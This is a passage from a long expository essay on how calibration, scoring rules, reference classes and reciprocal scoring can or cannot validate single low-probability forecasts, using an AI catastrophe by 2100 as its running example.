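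Hart describes a method called calibeating, which in the long run guarantees a Brier score better than another forecaster's by the amount of that forecaster's calibration term. It makes the same kind of correction as relabeling, but as the forecasts come in instead of afterwards. A person who saw C's forecasts and regularly learned the outcomes could improve on C's score without knowing anything else about the events.

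### Limits on computation and on theories

Sandroni's theorem allows the ignorant forecaster unlimited computing power. Fortnow and Vohra, whose result the survey describes, designed a test that exploits this assumption. The test treats a sequence of outcomes as a large number followed by a list of its factors. If the list is correct and the forecaster did not consider it highly probable, she fails. Checking a list of factors is easy, but finding the factors of a large number is believed to be hard, and much modern encryption depends on that difficulty. An ignorant forecaster could be sure of passing only if she could find the factors herself.

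This shows that some quick tests are hard to pass without knowledge, but ordinary calibration tests are not among them, because the method of drawing lots can pass them with only a few simple calculations a day.

A tester can also restrict the theories she will consider. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) requires theories whose unknown quantities can be learned from data. The forecaster must name a date by which she will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about later frequencies. An expert who knows the true probabilities passes, and an uninformed forecaster cannot manipulate the test. The test suits coin tosses or insurance claims much better than an AI catastrophe, which may have no later frequencies to predict.

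*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) instead gives the tester a prior. The tester compares the probability of the observed outcomes under the expert's forecasts with their probability under her own. According to her prior, she will probably distinguish informed experts from uninformed ones. However, her test can reject an informed expert when she would quickly have learned the true probabilities herself.

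### Calibration within many groups

Computer scientists use a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups of cases. For example, a hospital might require that 10 percent of the women given a 10 percent risk of an illness develop it, and that the same hold for patients over 70 and for diabetics. A related standard, outcome indistinguishability, requires that no test from a given collection be able to distinguish the real outcomes from artificial ones generated at random with the forecast probabilities.

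Forecaster A would fail if one of the groups were the 20 questions to which B gave 0.4, because A gave each of those events 0.1 and 8 of them happened. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a test by Feinberg and Stewart that groups questions this way, checking whether each forecaster is calibrated on the questions to which the others gave particular probabilities. An ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing it.

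Requiring calibration within a fixed list of groups is a weaker test than it looks. The method that passes every computable check also starts with no knowledge and learns patterns from feedback. But once its forecasts are calibrated within many informative groups, they contain much of the information in those groups. They can still miss patterns that nobody thought to include.

A short record has too few questions to divide into many groups. If a tester divides 100 questions into ten groups of ten and every event has a 10 percent chance, about a third of the groups will contain no events. Even a perfect forecaster would look miscalibrated in those groups.

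### Choosing easy questions

There are much simpler ways to build a calibrated record. A person can roll a ten-sided die hundreds of times and, before each roll, give a 10 percent probability to a seven. She will very probably be well calibrated at 10 percent, but this gives us no reason to trust her when she gives 10 percent to an AI catastrophe. Someone who answers only questions with obvious answers can likewise earn a good record at 99 percent.

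A forecaster can also use easy questions to hide bad forecasts. Suppose she gives a 10 percent chance to each of 20 political events, and six of them happen. She then gives a 10 percent chance to each of 40 things that she knows will not happen. Her record at 10 percent is now six out of 60, which is perfect calibration. Her Brier score also improves, from 0.25 to 0.09, because the added questions are easy.

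To prevent this, someone else can choose the questions and give all the forecasters the same ones. If the forecaster had to answer the 40 easy questions, her 10 percent would score worse on them than an honest 0. Dawid lets the tester select almost any questions as long as she does so before seeing the outcomes, because otherwise she could produce whatever frequency she wanted.

Someone can quote the base rate even when the questions are fixed, and with feedback they don't need to know it beforehand. In an example of Dawid's, a forecaster who has seen r wet days out of n gives rain a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2), so after 10 wet days in 100 she says about 0.11. If the frequency of rain stabilizes, she will be calibrated in the long run.

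### Records of tens or hundreds of questions

The guarantees for ignorant forecasters are weak on short records. Hart proves that N³ questions are enough to guarantee an expected average distance of at most 1/N between forecasts and frequencies, so a distance of 0.1 takes 1,000 questions and 0.01 takes a million. For 100 questions and ten possible forecasts, his calculation guarantees only an expected distance of at most about 0.21. If the measure of calibration treats nearby forecasts as similar, as in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024), the guaranteed error shrinks faster, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions.

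These guarantees cover the worst possible outcomes, and a lucky or well-informed forecaster can do much better. The methods also require the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. In a tournament where people answer 100 questions in one week and learn the results months later, nobody can adjust later forecasts to offset earlier errors.

Probably few people with calibrated records on 100 questions, therefore, got them by drawing lots. Foster and Hart do suggest that good calibration may be so common among election forecasters and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) partly because errors are easy to balance. They do not claim that these forecasters balance their errors on purpose, and they note that forecasters also face stronger tests, such as the Brier score.

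When a record is short, easy questions and base rates are a much more serious concern than the theorems. If someone else chose the questions, a calibrated record is some evidence that we can take a forecaster's probabilities at face value on similar questions. For evidence that she knows which events are more likely, we have to look at her resolution, or at whether she did better than the base rate and other forecasters on the same questions.

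## What could make a single forecast of 10 percent correct?

An AI catastrophe by 2100 will happen once or not at all. Even a forecaster with a long and excellent record may have chosen the wrong number for this question. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several things that could make her forecast of 10 percent correct: its fit with her other opinions, an objective chance of catastrophe, how often other events she gives a 10 percent chance happen, and how often catastrophe happens across hypothetical versions of the century.

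### Coherence and an eventual score

Bruno de Finetti held that a probability is nothing more than a person's degree of belief. As Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, explains this view, a forecaster's 40 percent for rain tomorrow states the odds at which she would bet on rain. She isn't estimating an unknown true probability, so another forecaster can give a different number without either of them being mistaken. (Betting odds are an awkward measure here, because a bet that pays out only after a catastrophe may be worth little to the winner.)

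A subjectivist can still criticize the 10 percent if it doesn't fit the forecaster's other credences. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI systems able to overpower humanity will arrive before 2100, and a 40 percent chance that they will cause a catastrophe by then if they do arrive. Coherence commits her to at least a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, so her 10 percent is too low by her own standards. After 2100 the subjectivist can also give her a Brier score, which will be 0.01 if there was no catastrophe and 0.81 if there was one. But a bad score doesn't show that she made a mistake. Someone who gives a fair die a one-in-six chance of landing on six scores 0.69 when it does, even though that was the right credence.

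De Finetti did find a link between personal credences and frequencies. A person regards a series of events as exchangeable if the order of the outcomes makes no difference to her credences. In seven coin tosses, for example, she thinks that four heads and three tails are equally likely in any order. De Finetti proved that she must then be certain that the frequency of heads would settle at some value if the tosses went on forever. If she learned that value and nothing else, she would have to adopt it as her credence in heads for each toss.

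The forecaster could use this result if she knew of a series of events that she had no reason to distinguish from the development of advanced AI. Dawid thinks people usually know too much about a particular case to treat it as interchangeable with others. Without such a series, a forecast of 1 percent can be as coherent as one of 10 percent, provided the forecaster adjusts her other credences to match. De Finetti would say that we can ask for nothing more than coherence. But an official choosing between the two forecasts wants to know more than whether each is coherent.

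### The objective chance

According to Tang, Alan Hájek argues in an unpublished paper that credence aims at objective chance in the way that belief aims at truth. A forecast of 10 percent would then be correct if the objective chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent. This defines correctness for a single forecast without referring to any other events.

David Lewis's Principal Principle gives a reason to want credence to match chance. Someone who learns that the chance of an event is 0.6, and learns nothing else, should have a credence of 0.6 in it. Dawid describes chance on this view as an expert whom everyone should trust. He adds that the principle does not provide a way to find out what the chance is.

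The event may not have a chance between 0 and 100 percent for the forecast to match. Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer hold that in a deterministic universe every event has a chance of either 0 or 100 percent, while Barry Loewer and Carl Hoefer disagree. If the universe is deterministic and Lewis and Schaffer are right, every forecast other than 0 or 100 percent is incorrect, including 10 percent and 1 percent.

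Chances also change over time. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent today, but will fall to 2 percent if governments sign a treaty and rise to 18 percent if they don't, with both outcomes equally likely. The forecaster's 10 percent is correct today but will be incorrect once the governments decide either way. By 2101 the chance will be 0 or 100 percent. So a forecast can match the chance only as of a particular date, and if the forecaster misses the news, her forecast will stop matching it even if her reasoning is sound.

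Tang's listener gives each of Jack's statements a credence of 0.6, although its objective probability is always 0 or 1. So a credence can be sensible without matching the chance. The AI forecaster may be in a similar position. If the chance of catastrophe is very high or very low, depending on technical facts nobody knows yet, a credence in between could be the best response to her evidence even though it is certain to differ from the chance.

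### Her other 10 percent forecasts

Suppose the forecaster has given 10 percent to 100 unrelated events, including an AI catastrophe, and ten of the other 99 have happened. Her final count will be 10 or 11 out of 100, depending on whether there is a catastrophe. She is well calibrated at 10 percent either way, so we cannot tell from her record whether 10 percent was the correct forecast for the catastrophe.

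The same problem arises for predictions of violent crime. Imrey and Dawid, in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015), point out that a group's risk is the average of its members' individual risks, and that the outcomes do not fully determine those individual risks. If a group of 100 released prisoners has a risk of 10 percent, each prisoner may have a 10 percent risk, or ten may be certain to reoffend and the other 90 certain not to. Likewise, the forecaster's 100 events could have an average probability of 10 percent even if the probability of an AI catastrophe is one in a thousand. We can use her record to assess her policy for saying 10 percent, but that leaves open what a good policy shows about a single forecast.

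Dawid considers whether a much stricter test could identify the right probability for each event. He requires a weather forecaster to be calibrated on every set of days that someone could select using only the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. He proved that if two forecasters have the same information and both pass in the long run, the difference between their forecasts must shrink toward zero. Frequencies alone would then almost determine what each forecaster should say.

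However, they do not determine any single forecast, because the test concerns an endless series, and changing a few forecasts in it makes no difference to the result. A forecaster who passes with 10 percent for an AI catastrophe would also pass with 1 percent or 90 percent.

Dawid's result also applies only to forecasters with the same information. Someone who knows only when it rained in the past and someone who also knows the wind speed and temperature may both pass the test, even though their forecasts differ. On the days when the less informed forecaster says 40 percent, the better informed one will give various numbers that average 40 percent. For Dawid, this is why intermediate probabilities make sense even in a deterministic world. A forecast can be right relative to limited information even if complete information would justify certainty.

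### Van Fraassen's and Shimony's calibration arguments

Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony argued in the 1980s that calibration can explain why credences should be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of their standard. A credence of 0.2 in a proposition is actually calibrated if one-fifth of the propositions of that kind are true. It is hypothetically calibrated if the share of true ones would approach one-fifth as more propositions of that kind were added. Dunn notes that van Fraassen did not offer calibration as an account of reliability. Van Fraassen thought calibration, rather than closeness to the truth, was the main goal of credence.

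Van Fraassen's argument assumes that a rational person will not adopt credences that could not possibly reach this goal. Consider again a person with a credence of 0.2 in catastrophe and 0.7 in no catastrophe. If two out of ten similar situations lead to catastrophe, eight do not, so 0.2 fits the frequencies and 0.7 does not. Whatever the frequencies are, they add up to 1, so the two credences can never both match them. Coherent credences, by contrast, match the frequencies in some possible world. (Actual frequencies are always fractions, so only the hypothetical version allows credences that are irrational numbers.)

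The encyclopedia lists several objections. Suppose the first of 1,000 coin tosses lands heads and all the others land tails. A credence of 0.001 in heads on the first toss is then perfectly calibrated, even though a higher credence would have been closer to the truth. Defenders can reply that credences should aim at calibration rather than truth, but that is the point in dispute. Another objection is that a rational person need not keep the best possible result open. Someone offered a choice between a certain £99 and a gamble that pays £100 or nothing may reasonably take the £99.

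Even if the arguments succeed, they do not help to choose between 10 percent and 1 percent, because each forecast matches the frequencies in some possible world. One catastrophe in ten similar situations would vindicate the first forecaster, and one in a hundred would vindicate the second. The arguments also do not establish which situations are similar. According to the encyclopedia, their proponents do not claim that there is one correct standard of similarity, and treat the standard a person uses as part of that person's state of mind.

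Van Fraassen's idea of potential calibration comes closer to assessing a single forecast. Tang illustrates it with a calibrated weather forecaster and a counterpart who makes the same first prediction and then dies. The counterpart has no track record, but his one prediction seems just as justified. One reason to think so is that he would have been calibrated if he had lived and kept making the same predictions as the first forecaster.

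### Repeating a forecast that has no repetitions

If the weather forecaster had lived, there would clearly have been more mornings on which to forecast rain. It is much less clear what it would mean to keep forecasting whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. We could imagine the forecaster judging other questions in the same way, or the century happening many times.

When an event cannot be repeated, Tang prefers to look at similar cases. He describes Ida, who hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809 and gives this a credence of 0.9. The similar cases are other propositions to which Ida gives 0.9, such as other claims about Darwin that she hears from her teacher. If about 90 percent of these are true, her credence in the date may well be justified.

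Tang uses a suggestion of William Alston's to decide which cases are similar. A psychological mechanism produced Ida's credence, and the similar cases are those in which the same mechanism would operate. If the mechanism responds to whatever her biology teacher says about Darwin, the similar cases include those where the teacher speaks at a different pitch but not those where her father makes the claim. Alston's suggestion assumes that there is always one definite mechanism, and Tang does not claim to have fully solved the problem.

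*What is justified credence?* describes a process so narrowly that it covers only one credence in one proposition on one ground, which keeps the question the same. The relevant frequency is then the share of catastrophes by 2100 among the nearby worlds and times at which the forecaster has that ground. Pettigrew's claim that the same credences are justified on Dunn's and Tang's theories depends on this narrow description. With a broader one, the two theories can give different verdicts on a forecast of a one-off event. When the forecaster's way of judging leads her to say 10 percent on other questions, the event might happen about 10 percent of the time, even though a catastrophe happens in hardly any nearby world.

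### What stays the same in nearby worlds?

Dunn's nearby worlds share the non-accidental patterns of the actual world, such as laws of nature, but differ in accidental facts. For AI, the accidents might include which company builds the most advanced systems, who wins an election, and whether an engineer notices a fault in time. The difficulty of making advanced systems safe seems more like a law of nature, at least to the extent that it follows from mathematics and how such systems learn.

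Suppose this difficulty decides the outcome. Then either nearly all nearby worlds contain a catastrophe or hardly any do, and 10 percent matches the frequency in neither case. If the frequency is exactly 0, the calibration term for her forecast is 0.1², or 0.01. If it is exactly 1, the term is 0.9², or 0.81. Hypothetical calibration was supposed to assess her forecast independently of the actual outcome, but these are the same as the two Brier scores she could get in 2101, once the outcome is known.

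The outcome might instead depend on how companies and governments happen to behave. If making systems safe is moderately difficult, perhaps about one in ten of the ways they could behave would end in catastrophe, and her 10 percent would be well calibrated. But people who study AI disagree about how much depends on these choices, so it is uncertain whether there is an intermediate frequency.

An example from arithmetic suggests that holding all the deciding facts fixed is a mistake. Suppose someone who has not calculated the billionth digit of pi gives 10 percent to its being a 7. The proposition is either true in every possible world or false in every one, so no frequency across worlds could match her 10 percent. Yet her credence is sensible, and Tang's approach explains why: about one in ten of the known digits of pi are 7s, and she has no reason to treat this one differently. Someone forecasting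 an AI catastrophe has no comparable set of known cases.

She could also let the difficulty of AI safety vary, since she does not know how hard it is. Suppose, for simplicity, that it is either hard or easy. If it is hard, a catastrophe happens in 90 percent of the ways the century could go, and if it is easy, in 0.1 percent. The overall frequency then depends on the weight given to the worlds where AI safety is hard.

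| Weight given to worlds where safety is hard | Overall frequency of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | about 1 percent |
| 11 percent | about 10 percent |
| 50 percent | about 45 percent |

The 10 percent forecaster and the 1 percent forecaster could agree about everything in this example except the weight, so an account of hypothetical calibration would have to supply the weight to determine which of them is right.

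Counting worlds does not supply the weights, because there are infinitely many worlds of each kind and one can divide them up in different ways. If the forecaster uses her own credences as weights, her forecast will match the weighted frequency however strange those credences are, so this test is no stricter than de Finetti's requirement of coherence. The most natural choice is to weight the possibilities by how well the evidence supports them, but the frequency then merely restates a judgment about the evidence. These weights also raise the worry about circularity that made Tang avoid logical probabilities. Beddor must choose weights too, since his average over similar worlds depends on which worlds count as similar and how often each kind appears among them.

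### Is there a fact about what the frequency would be?

Hájek has objected that hypothetical frequencies may not be well defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a limiting frequency requires a unique sequence of ever larger sets of similar propositions. If a coin lands heads infinitely often and tails infinitely often, we can list the same results so that one in two is heads or so that one in ten is heads. Hypothetical versions of the twenty-first century do not come in any order, unlike coin tosses, which at least come in order of time.

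The definition also requires a fact about what the frequency of heads would have been if someone had tossed a coin 1,001 times instead of 1,000. But if the extra toss could have landed either way, it is hard to see what would make one answer true. Likewise, if catastrophe in a given century is partly a matter of chance, we cannot say that exactly ten of 100 repetitions of that century would have ended in catastrophe, because nine or twelve might have.

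Dawid discusses people who interpret the probability of a unique weather event as an average over repetitions of the entire history of the weather on Earth. He finds this closer to science fiction than to science. We observe only one universe, he says, so we can make no practical use of the others. But he allows that imagined futures can help people understand a probability. In a survey by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, a woman in Athens explained a 30 percent forecast by saying, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow."

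A reliabilist can answer that a frequency might justify the forecaster's 10 percent even if nobody ever knows that frequency, just as a belief can be justified without anyone knowing that it is. This reply is consistent, but it does not help a listener choose between the forecasts of 10 percent and 1 percent.

### The reference class problem

A proposition belongs to many classes of similar propositions, and the frequency of true propositions usually differs from class to class. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem. *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'* describes it as perhaps the hardest problem for Hans Reichenbach, who defined probabilities as limiting frequencies and so had to assign each single event to a class.

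Dawid gives the example of Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the frequency with which he fails other exams, or the frequency with which other students fail this one. If Karl fails 10 percent of his other exams and 40 percent of other students fail statistics, his risk is 10 percent by the first measure and 40 percent by the second. Neither measure takes account of everything a teacher might know about Karl and the exam.

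For an AI catastrophe, the choice of class could account for the whole difference between the two forecasters. Suppose each starts from earlier technologies, none of which killed a tenth of humanity within five years, and applies the rule mentioned earlier, which gives an event that has happened r times in n cases a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2). One forecaster thinks only eight earlier technologies changed the world enough to be comparable with AI, so she says 1/10. The other counts 98 and says 1/100, and no calculation can determine which list of technologies is right.

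People often suggest using the frequency in the narrowest reference class that fits everything one knows. Dawid examines this with the case of Sam, who wants to know his risk of dying in the next 12 months. An insurer can look at people who share Sam's age, sex and smoking habits. Adding his diet and exercise makes the class more relevant but smaller, and if the insurer keeps adding details, only Sam is left. Dawid sees little evidence that the frequency would settle at a stable value as the class narrows. With AI, the class shrinks to a single member much sooner, because no earlier technology could plan and act for itself.

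Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist theories of probability, and not only frequency theories, as some philosophers assume. Other versions avoid the problem, but he calls them "no-theory" theories because they don't make clear why probability should guide what people think and do. On de Finetti's view, for example, a forecaster's probabilities need only be coherent, so she doesn't have to choose a reference class. But a government then has no reason to act on her 10 percent rather than on someone else's 1 percent. If her forecast should also match a frequency, someone has to specify which one.

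In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek offers a partial solution. He treats all probability as conditional to dissolve the metaphysical problem of what an event's probability is. A catastrophe would have one probability given that a powerful new technology arrives and another given that the technology can make its own plans, and it would have no probability apart from such conditions. Both numbers could be correct. Hájek concedes that this leaves the epistemological problem of which probability a person should use. That is the problem that matters to a government, which has to act on one number or the other.

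Calling the forecaster's 10 percent a credence instead of a chance does not remove this problem. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) makes this point about all probabilities for individual cases. It argues that people need to know which objective considerations should constrain their credences.

### Do weather forecasts face the same problem?

If these objections showed that no single forecast can be correct, they would also rule out correct forecasts of tomorrow's weather, since no two days are exactly alike. No two patients are exactly alike either. Yet *Two Problems of Direct Inference* notes that insurers, weather forecasters and doctors routinely draw conclusions about single cases from frequencies. According to the survey that Dawid cites, meteorologists who forecast a 30 percent chance of rain mean that when conditions are like today's, it rains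 the next day three times out of ten. Although someone has to decide what counts as "like today's", people still find the forecasts useful and check how good they are.

Dawid defends single forecasts in a similar way. His example is Cain, a prisoner who may be released on parole. Dawid would consider everything he knows about Cain and other prisoners, then state the odds at which he would bet that Cain will commit a violent act. The odds express only his personal credence, but others can test his forecasts about many prisoners against what happened. If the forecasts pass, people can have "some limited confidence" in the one about Cain. Dawid rejects judging his forecasts by how close they are to each prisoner's true risk, because he thinks no such risk exists.

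This defense shows that a forecast can be meaningful and worth assessing even if the event happens only once and nobody can name a uniquely correct reference class. It supports the AI forecaster less than the meteorologist, because outcomes can help a meteorologist choose the class. If one forecaster groups days by air pressure and another groups them by month, a year of results will show whose forecasts are better. An AI forecaster choosing between a reference class of eight earlier technologies and one of 98 has no collection of past AI catastrophes, or of centuries that avoided them, to test the choice against.

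A meteorologist can also use past outcomes to weight the possibilities. The atmosphere is in a different state each day, so the share of similar days that turned out wet shows how often the hidden details led to rain. The difficulty of making advanced AI safe does not vary from one trial to the next. If it is a single fixed fact, experiments may reveal more about it, but there is no frequency with which the problem turns out to be hard.

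Dawid suggests that a forecaster can sometimes make her forecasts easier to test by using less information. A parole board might consider only a few characteristics that many prisoners share, giving up some insight into Cain to get a number it can check. The AI forecaster can do the same by treating AI as one more new technology. She would then have more cases to learn from, but would ignore the features of AI that made her consider a catastrophe possible.

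## How many outcomes does it take to tell good low-probability forecasts from bad ones?

A century without an AI catastrophe would favor the 1 percent forecaster over the 10 percent forecaster by a factor of only 1.1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right would then be 52 percent confident in the 1 percent forecaster. Checking every year would add nothing, because the yearly factors multiply to the same 1.1. To learn which of the two gives better low probabilities, we need other questions on which they disagree and whose outcomes we can observe.

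### Twenty-one questions, or forty-two

Suppose the two forecasters answer a series of independent questions, and the first always says 10 percent while the second always says 1 percent. Each event that happens favors the higher forecast by a factor of 10, and each that doesn't favors the lower forecast by a factor of 1.1. Because the questions are independent, these factors multiply and their logarithms add, so we can calculate how much evidence each question provides on average.

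If 10 percent is right, the average evidence per question for the higher forecast is

0.1 × ln 10 − 0.9 × ln 1.1 = 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144.

If 1 percent is right, the average evidence per question for the lower forecast is

0.99 × ln 1.1 − 0.01 × ln 10 = 0.094 − 0.023 = 0.071.

Evidence of 20 to 1 is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit). We can expect that much after about 21 questions if the 10 percent forecast is right, and after about 42 if the 1 percent forecast is right.

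These are averages, and a short series can easily mislead. The table shows what might happen with 21 questions if 10 percent is right.

| Events that happen | Chance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 percent | 7 to 1 for the 1 percent forecaster |
| 1 | 26 percent | 1.5 to 1 for the 10 percent forecaster |
| 2 | 28 percent | 16 to 1 for the 10 percent forecaster |
| 3 or more | 35 percent | at least 180 to 1 for the 10 percent forecaster |

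So there is only about a one-in-three chance of reaching 20 to 1. With 100 questions, the chance of reaching 20 to 1 in favor of the right forecaster is 94 percent if 10 percent is right and 92 percent if 1 percent is right. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a newsletter article by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, which first identified superforecasters, gives a similar figure for forecasting in general, on the order of 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The project needed nine months to collect enough questions.

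Lower probabilities require far more questions. To expect evidence of 20 to 1 between forecasts of 1 percent and 0.1 percent, we need about 213 questions if 1 percent is right and about 445 if 0.1 percent is right. An event still favors the higher forecast by a factor of 10, but events are much rarer, and each non-event favors the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.009. Between forecasts of 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent, the number of questions needed grows roughly tenfold again.

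Both forecasters may also be wrong. If such events happen about 4 percent of the time, the evidence for the two forecasts balances out on average, and a longer series would not reliably favor either.

### Questions with a shared cause

Questions about AI progress are not independent. How fast AI improves in general partly determines whether a model passes a certain exam by next year, whether a company automates most of its programming and whether spending on data centers doubles.

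If the outcomes of every pair of questions have a correlation of r, the variance of the observed frequency is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for n independent questions. The n questions then carry about as much information on the frequency as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 questions are worth about 9. A thousand are worth 9.9, and no number of them is worth more than 10.

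Even a modest correlation between outcomes can make the worse forecaster look much better. Suppose AI progress over the next year is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each of 100 events has a 19.5 percent chance if progress is fast and a 0.5 percent chance if it is slow. A forecaster who doesn't know which it will be should give each event 10 percent, and the correlation between outcomes is about 0.1. If progress is slow, there is a 61 percent chance that none of the events will happen, so the overall chance that none happen is about 30 percent. If none do, someone who treated the questions as independent would calculate odds of nearly 14,000 to 1 in favor of the 1 percent forecaster, although 10 percent was the right forecast on the evidence available.

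The problem is worst when people answer all the questions on the same day. If the questions resolve one after another and the forecasters can revise their answers, they will learn from the first few outcomes whether progress is fast or slow. We can then multiply the factors for the revised forecasts without assuming independence, because each one is already conditional on the earlier outcomes. Using questions on unrelated subjects would also reduce the correlation, but we would learn less about how the forecasters think about AI.

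### When nobody is left to keep score

Forecasts of human extinction have a further defect. If extinction happens, nobody will score them.

Under ordinary Brier scoring, a forecaster whose credence in extinction is 10 percent expects a penalty of 0.09 if she reports it honestly and 0.10 if she says 0, so honesty is better. If she is scored only when humanity survives, her expected penalty for reporting a probability x is 0.9x², which is 0.009 if she is honest and 0 if she says 0. With this scoring, saying 0 minimizes her expected penalty whatever her credence is, provided she thinks survival is possible, so the rule is no longer proper. The logarithmic score has the same flaw.

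Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy after the quarter ends. A bankrupt firm will not pay, so the employee does best to report no risk. Lehmann thinks a global catastrophe raises the same problem, because experts will not care much about a reward that arrives after it. This applies even to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, though most people would survive to see the forecasts scored.

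Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule stays proper if the forecaster's score counts only with some fixed probability, even a small one. For example, a journal could ask for forecasts about whether ten studies will replicate, then repeat one of them chosen at random. The incentive to be honest weakens when the chance of being scored depends on the answer.

Even if forecasters need no reward to be honest, the evidence for comparing their forecasts of extinction is one-sided. Anyone who compares them in 2101 will be living in a world where humanity survived, so the comparison can only favor the lower forecast, regardless of which was better.

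### Predicting other forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. An organizer divides forecasters with strong records into two groups that cannot communicate. Each forecaster's prize depends on how close her forecast is to the other group's median. The organizer can pay within days, even if the question is about the next century.

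The idea is that someone trying to predict a careful group's answer should study the question as carefully as the group will. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on because each expects the others to choose it.

But people can settle on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie predicting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could agree on 0 without doing any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. To rule out the low-effort agreements, Karger and colleagues assume that one of the three always works hard, that the others know this, and that anyone who works hard expects others who work hard to reach the same answer.

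That last assumption is doubtful for AI catastrophe, because people who have studied the question for years still disagree. Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability is 10 percent but expects the other group's median to be 3 percent. If she cares only about the prize, she should say 3 percent. If she cares equally about being close to the truth and close to the group, and her losses grow with the square of each distance, she should say 6.5 percent.

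Private knowledge creates a similar difficulty. Lehmann describes a game in which two players earn a reward if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx is more likely to win the reward by writing "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. A specialist who has noticed an overlooked danger in AI systems would have the same reason to leave it out of her forecast. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information internally. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent. But people who read the same sources tend to miss the same things, so the real chance could be much higher.

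### Tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,284 people recruited online. They asked ten questions with answers due on June 30, about COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, the weather, the stock market and oil prices. For each quantity, participants gave a middle estimate and four other values to express their uncertainty. Chance determined how the researchers would award bonuses of $100:

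- 423 people competed to be closest to the actual outcomes.
- 428 people competed to be closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters.
- 433 people entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference.

The table gives the median error of each group's middle estimates, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average. More negative numbers are better.

| Group | Median error | Median time spent |
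|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Scored on the panel's forecasts | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Lottery | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

Predicting the panel therefore worked about as well as predicting reality, and both worked better than having no reason to be accurate. On a secondary measure that used all five values, the people who predicted the panel did slightly worse than those scored on outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61), a statistically significant difference. That measure is hard to interpret because it averages the squared distance of every value from the outcome, so a participant would do best by giving the same number five times and expressing no uncertainty.

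Lehmann objects that this was not quite a test of reciprocal scoring. The participants were predicting a panel that probably knew more than they did and was competing for a prize based on the actual outcomes, whereas reciprocal scoring has people predict peers who are predicting them in turn. He also suspects that skilled forecasters would be better at colluding. He cites an experiment in which Gao and colleagues had people repeatedly play a simple game that rewarded matching reports. The players soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while people paid a flat fee were more truthful. However, that game was unusually easy to exploit, and telling the truth took no effort, which favored the flat fee.

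The experiment also did not cover rare events, but Lehmann reports a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues on proxy scoring, a related method that can score each person against the average of everyone's forecasts. For low-probability events, proxy scoring and the Brier score improved accuracy by about the same amount over simply asking people what they thought.

In their other study, Karger and colleagues did have two skilled teams predict each other's forecasts. In August 2020, about two dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how that number would change under each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. The teams ranked the policies' effects on 2020 deaths similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Nobody can observe those effects directly, since most of the policies never came into force in the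 form described.

But the total number of deaths could be checked. The median forecast was 280,000 for 2020, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, and the count had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. In an anonymous survey afterward, seven of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed, though they put the average difference at only 15 percent.

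One pandemic is a small test, and its deaths in successive years share a cause. Still, it shows that skilled people can agree about policies while jointly underestimating a disaster. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They also say that the method fails if forecasters can guess the other team's views without studying the question. For AI catastrophe, forecasters could do this by looking up what earlier groups of superforecasters said.

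Reciprocal scoring measures how well a person predicts informed opinion. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, the participants who were best at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This supports the lower probabilities only if people who are better at predicting opinion are also more accurate about the rest of the century.

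### Nearer questions

Another substitute is to ask about earlier events that bear on the catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want forecasters to choose questions whose answers would change their long-run estimates. Their example starts with whether AI systems will solve more than 70 percent of a standard set of programming problems by 2030, then asks whether the world economy will be growing by more than 15 percent a year by 2045, and finally whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. They contrast this with a sequence that starts with whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, which has no bearing on AI.

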